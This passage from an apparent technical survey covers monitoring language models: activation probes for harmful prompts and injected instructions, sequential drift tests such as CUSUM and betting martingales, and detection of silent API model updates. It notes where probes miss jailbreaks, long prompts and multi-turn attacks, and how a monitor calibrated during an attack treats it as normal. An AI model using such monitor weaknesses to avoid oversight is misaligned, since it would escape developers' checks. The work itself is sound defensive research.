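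The problems fell into about five groups when the threshold for equivalence was a rank correlation of 0.6. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, even though order does not affect the sum. The model's accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. A researcher who studied only problems with a longer first number could therefore have found a circuit that described the others poorly.

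The number of groups depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 kinds formed one group, and most of the separate groups appeared between 0.58 and 0.79. Some of the differences may be sampling noise.

Sun also tested a smaller model, phi-1.5, on logical expressions. In expressions with only "not", "True" and "False", adding parentheses never changes the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and adding them reduced its performance by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. The circuits differed here too, but performance was more stable. A different circuit is therefore a warning sign only if the two kinds of input should need the same computation.

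### Causal mechanisms on unfamiliar prompts

If a mechanism is necessary for a correct answer, checking whether it is intact on a new prompt should help predict whether the answer is right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. For each of five tasks, they chose two changes of input that lowered the model's accuracy, such as a different language or added typos. On indirect object identification, for example, rewording the prompts reduced accuracy from 98% to 71%.

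Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts with an intermediate variable that the model is known to compute, such as whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers find the part of the activation that encodes this variable, copy it from the model's run on the new prompt into its runs on several old prompts that it answered correctly, and check whether the outputs change as expected under the mechanism. This requires several extra runs of the model, but doesn't require knowing the correct answer to the new prompt.

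The table shows how well three methods separated correct answers from wrong ones, as AUC on familiar prompts and then on changed ones.

| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, different currency format | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Indirect object, different language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
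| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, prompt reworded | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation gave the best results on eight of the ten changes. On the price task, the probe was the most accurate method on familiar prompts but lost most of its advantage over chance when the currency format changed. Performance on familiar prompts was therefore a poor guide to which method would still work when the inputs changed.

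Probes trained on the causal variable's own location did better than last-token probes on some changes, but their score fell from 0.96 to 0.69 on the currency change. Counterfactual simulation had its largest advantage on tasks whose mechanism researchers already understood well. On the exam questions, which cover many subjects, counterfactual simulation only slightly outperformed the model's own confidence.

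### Probes on new kinds of input

A monitor may receive unfamiliar inputs as soon as it is deployed, because developers usually train probes on synthetic prompts. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) examined how many synthetic prompts a probe needs when the developer can describe the expected traffic in detail. On Gemma 3 27B, cutting the training set from 590 prompts to 80 lowered the AUC of probes for harmful and high-stakes prompts by a few hundredths. The AUC of probes for a third concept, "instruction", fell by up to 0.21. Real prompts gave a similar pattern, so the synthetic text was not the main reason for the difference.

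Some probes transfer well to new kinds of input. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect that an AI agent had read malicious instructions hidden in its data. Probes trained only on English transferred strongly to a Chinese copy of the tasks, and vice versa. *Legible Failures* (2026) used frozen probes to detect when a model had lost track of which fact belonged to which name. Across six models, the probes outperformed the model's own confidence by 0.10 on average after changes to the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the number of competing facts. Combining two of these changes removed the advantage in one of the six models.

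Other input changes harm probes more. Bakker and Louizos held the model fixed and moved probes from MATH, a set of competition problems, to the easier word problems in GSM8K. Ordinary probes had an AUC of 63.0%, and probes based on anchor prompts had 75.3%. But anchors made almost no difference between two datasets of harmful content, where ordinary probes averaged 78.3% and anchored ones 77.9%.

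Kramár and colleagues left long prompts out of their training data because including them raised training costs more than tenfold. On long prompts, averaging probes missed attacks, and probes that used attention to weight the words raised too many false alarms. Better probe designs fixed much of this, but jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained difficult. Kramár and colleagues recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed about 8% of prompts, the combined system made fewer errors than the probe alone, although the margins of error were wide.

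### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An engineer who monitors live traffic will want to test for a break repeatedly. Thirty independent daily tests at the 5% level raise at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If each day's test uses all the data accumulated so far, the tests overlap and the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still grows. Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, pointed out that if monitoring never stops, such tests signal a nonexistent break with probability one. This happens because a sum of n independent errors typically grows like √n but eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n.

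Their CUSUM method uses a boundary that grows slightly faster. The analyst first collects m observations for calibration, then predicts each new one from all the earlier ones and adds up the scaled errors w. The alarm sounds at observation n if

|wₘ₊₁ + … + wₙ| / s > √(n × [a² + ln(n/m)])

where s is the standard deviation of the errors and a² is −2 ln α, or 5.99 for a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. After 100 calibration observations and 100 new ones, the boundary is 36.6. A single test of the same 100 errors would reject at 19.6.

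The 5% figure is accurate when m is large, the errors are uncorrelated over time, and the calibration period contains no break. *Monitoring Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions* (Knorre, Wagner and Grupe, 2020) notes that an analyst may have to assume the last condition. If a company calibrates its monitor during an attack, the monitor will treat the attack as normal.

In simulations, Chu and colleagues found that the delay before an alarm depended on the size and timing of the change and on the noise. If a monitor for a single average is calibrated on 100 observations and the average then immediately shifts by half a standard deviation, the expected sum reaches the boundary after about 115 observations. If the same shift comes 400 observations later, it takes about 170. An immediate shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would never bring the expected sum to the boundary, because the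 predictions gradually adapt to the new average.

### Betting against stability

A test martingale also allows an analyst to check the data at any time. The analyst starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if it were true. Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies to monitoring, limits how often such a gambler gets rich:

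P(capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

An analyst who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

For example, an engineer could bet that a probe flags 2% of prompts, against a null of 1%. Each flagged prompt multiplies the capital by 0.02/0.01 = 2, and each unflagged one multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If the rate is lower, the capital shrinks on average, so the guarantee also covers the null "at most 1%". To tolerate a small increase, the engineer can bet against "at most 1.5%" instead.

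If the rate is 2% from the start, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 770 prompts. If the rate changes to 2% only after 10,000 prompts, the capital has shrunk by then and takes roughly 8,700 more prompts to reach 20. The engineer can avoid this long delay by dividing the initial capital between separate bets, one starting each day, with a stake of 1/(d(d + 1)) on day d. With 1,000 prompts a day and a change at the start of day 11, that day's bet can trigger the alarm after about 2,000 prompts.

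The guarantee requires the null hypothesis to hold for each prompt given everything that came before. The guarantee fails if one user sends 50 versions of the same harmless question, because a flag on the first makes flags on the rest likely. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which evaluates how models read financial charts, handles similar dependence by placing one bet on the average score of each independent episode. An engineer could likewise place one bet per user.

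*Who Drifted* (2026) shows why repeated tests need correction. It monitored AI systems that grade other models' answers. An ordinary test on a moving window, repeated after every observation at the 5% level, raised false alarms in 75% of stable sequences on one dataset and 67% on another. A betting method controlled the false-alarm rate and detected every type of drift tested. Page–Hinkley, a classical sequential test, also controlled false alarms after calibration but missed one subtle change.

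Guarding against false alarms can make a monitor miss changes. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) applied a betting monitor to a robot's estimates of its own state. With the largest drift tested, the monitor raised an alarm in only nine of 20 runs, each 500 steps long, and the median alarm came at step 143. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) monitored whether a model's probability forecasts matched the outcomes. Its method detected about as many changes as the strongest alternatives, but took much longer when the change affected only some of the inputs.

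### What can be monitored without labels

Farran's method needs to know the outcomes, and a company rarely knows which live prompts are harmful. Without labels, it can still track the distribution of probe scores, how often each SAE feature is active and how much of the activations the SAE fails to reconstruct. It cannot infer the probe's accuracy from these numbers alone. The rate at which the probe flags prompts is

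share harmful × detection rate + share harmless × false-positive rate

A rise from 1% to 2% in the share of prompts flagged could mean more attacks, more false alarms or both. Reviewing a sample of flagged prompts would distinguish these cases, but would not show how many attacks the probe misses. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the probe misses a quarter of them, a reviewer would have to read about 4,000 unflagged prompts to find one missed attack.

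### Silent updates behind an API

Many users reach a model only through an API, a service that accepts prompts over the internet and returns answers. They cannot see the model's weights or activations, so if the answers change, they cannot tell from their own traffic whether the model or the prompts have changed. Sending the same prompts repeatedly rules out a change in the prompts.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, asked two releases of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Accuracy was 84% with the March 2023 version and 51% with the June version. Because both versions received the same questions, a change in users' prompts could not explain the fall. The comparison did not show what had changed inside the model.

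Later researchers turned such comparisons into formal tests. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) collects answers from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then uses a version of MMD for text to test whether both sets come from the same distribution. The rank-based uniformity test needs only one API answer per prompt. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the user generates about 100 answers with a local copy and ranks the API's answer among them by probability. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. This test works only for models that the user can run locally.

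Some APIs also return the probability of each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used these to check 189 API endpoints every hour for over four months. The researchers reported a change only if their statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its running average and exceeded a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which users might have expected to stay the same. Two of the providers they contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

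*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests APIs that return only text by using "border inputs", prompts on which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, makes the choice between these tokens more sensitive to tiny changes in the model. If an update moves two tied scores apart by 0.01, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.2% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99.9% at 0.001. On a benchmark of small changes, the method was about as accurate as methods that use token probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only test.

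Because even harmless changes can trigger such a sensitive alarm, the user should follow it up with a test that has a tolerance.

An API user can also run a probe on a different model whose weights they control. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* fed text from other models' sessions into Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and applied the probe to Qwen's activations. The paper suggests this method for detecting injected instructions when a closed model's activations are unavailable. Because the user can hold Qwen's weights fixed, a lasting change in the scores must come from the text. But that text includes the closed model's own responses, which a silent update could change. The user would have to score the incoming prompts and documents separately to tell changed inputs from an update.
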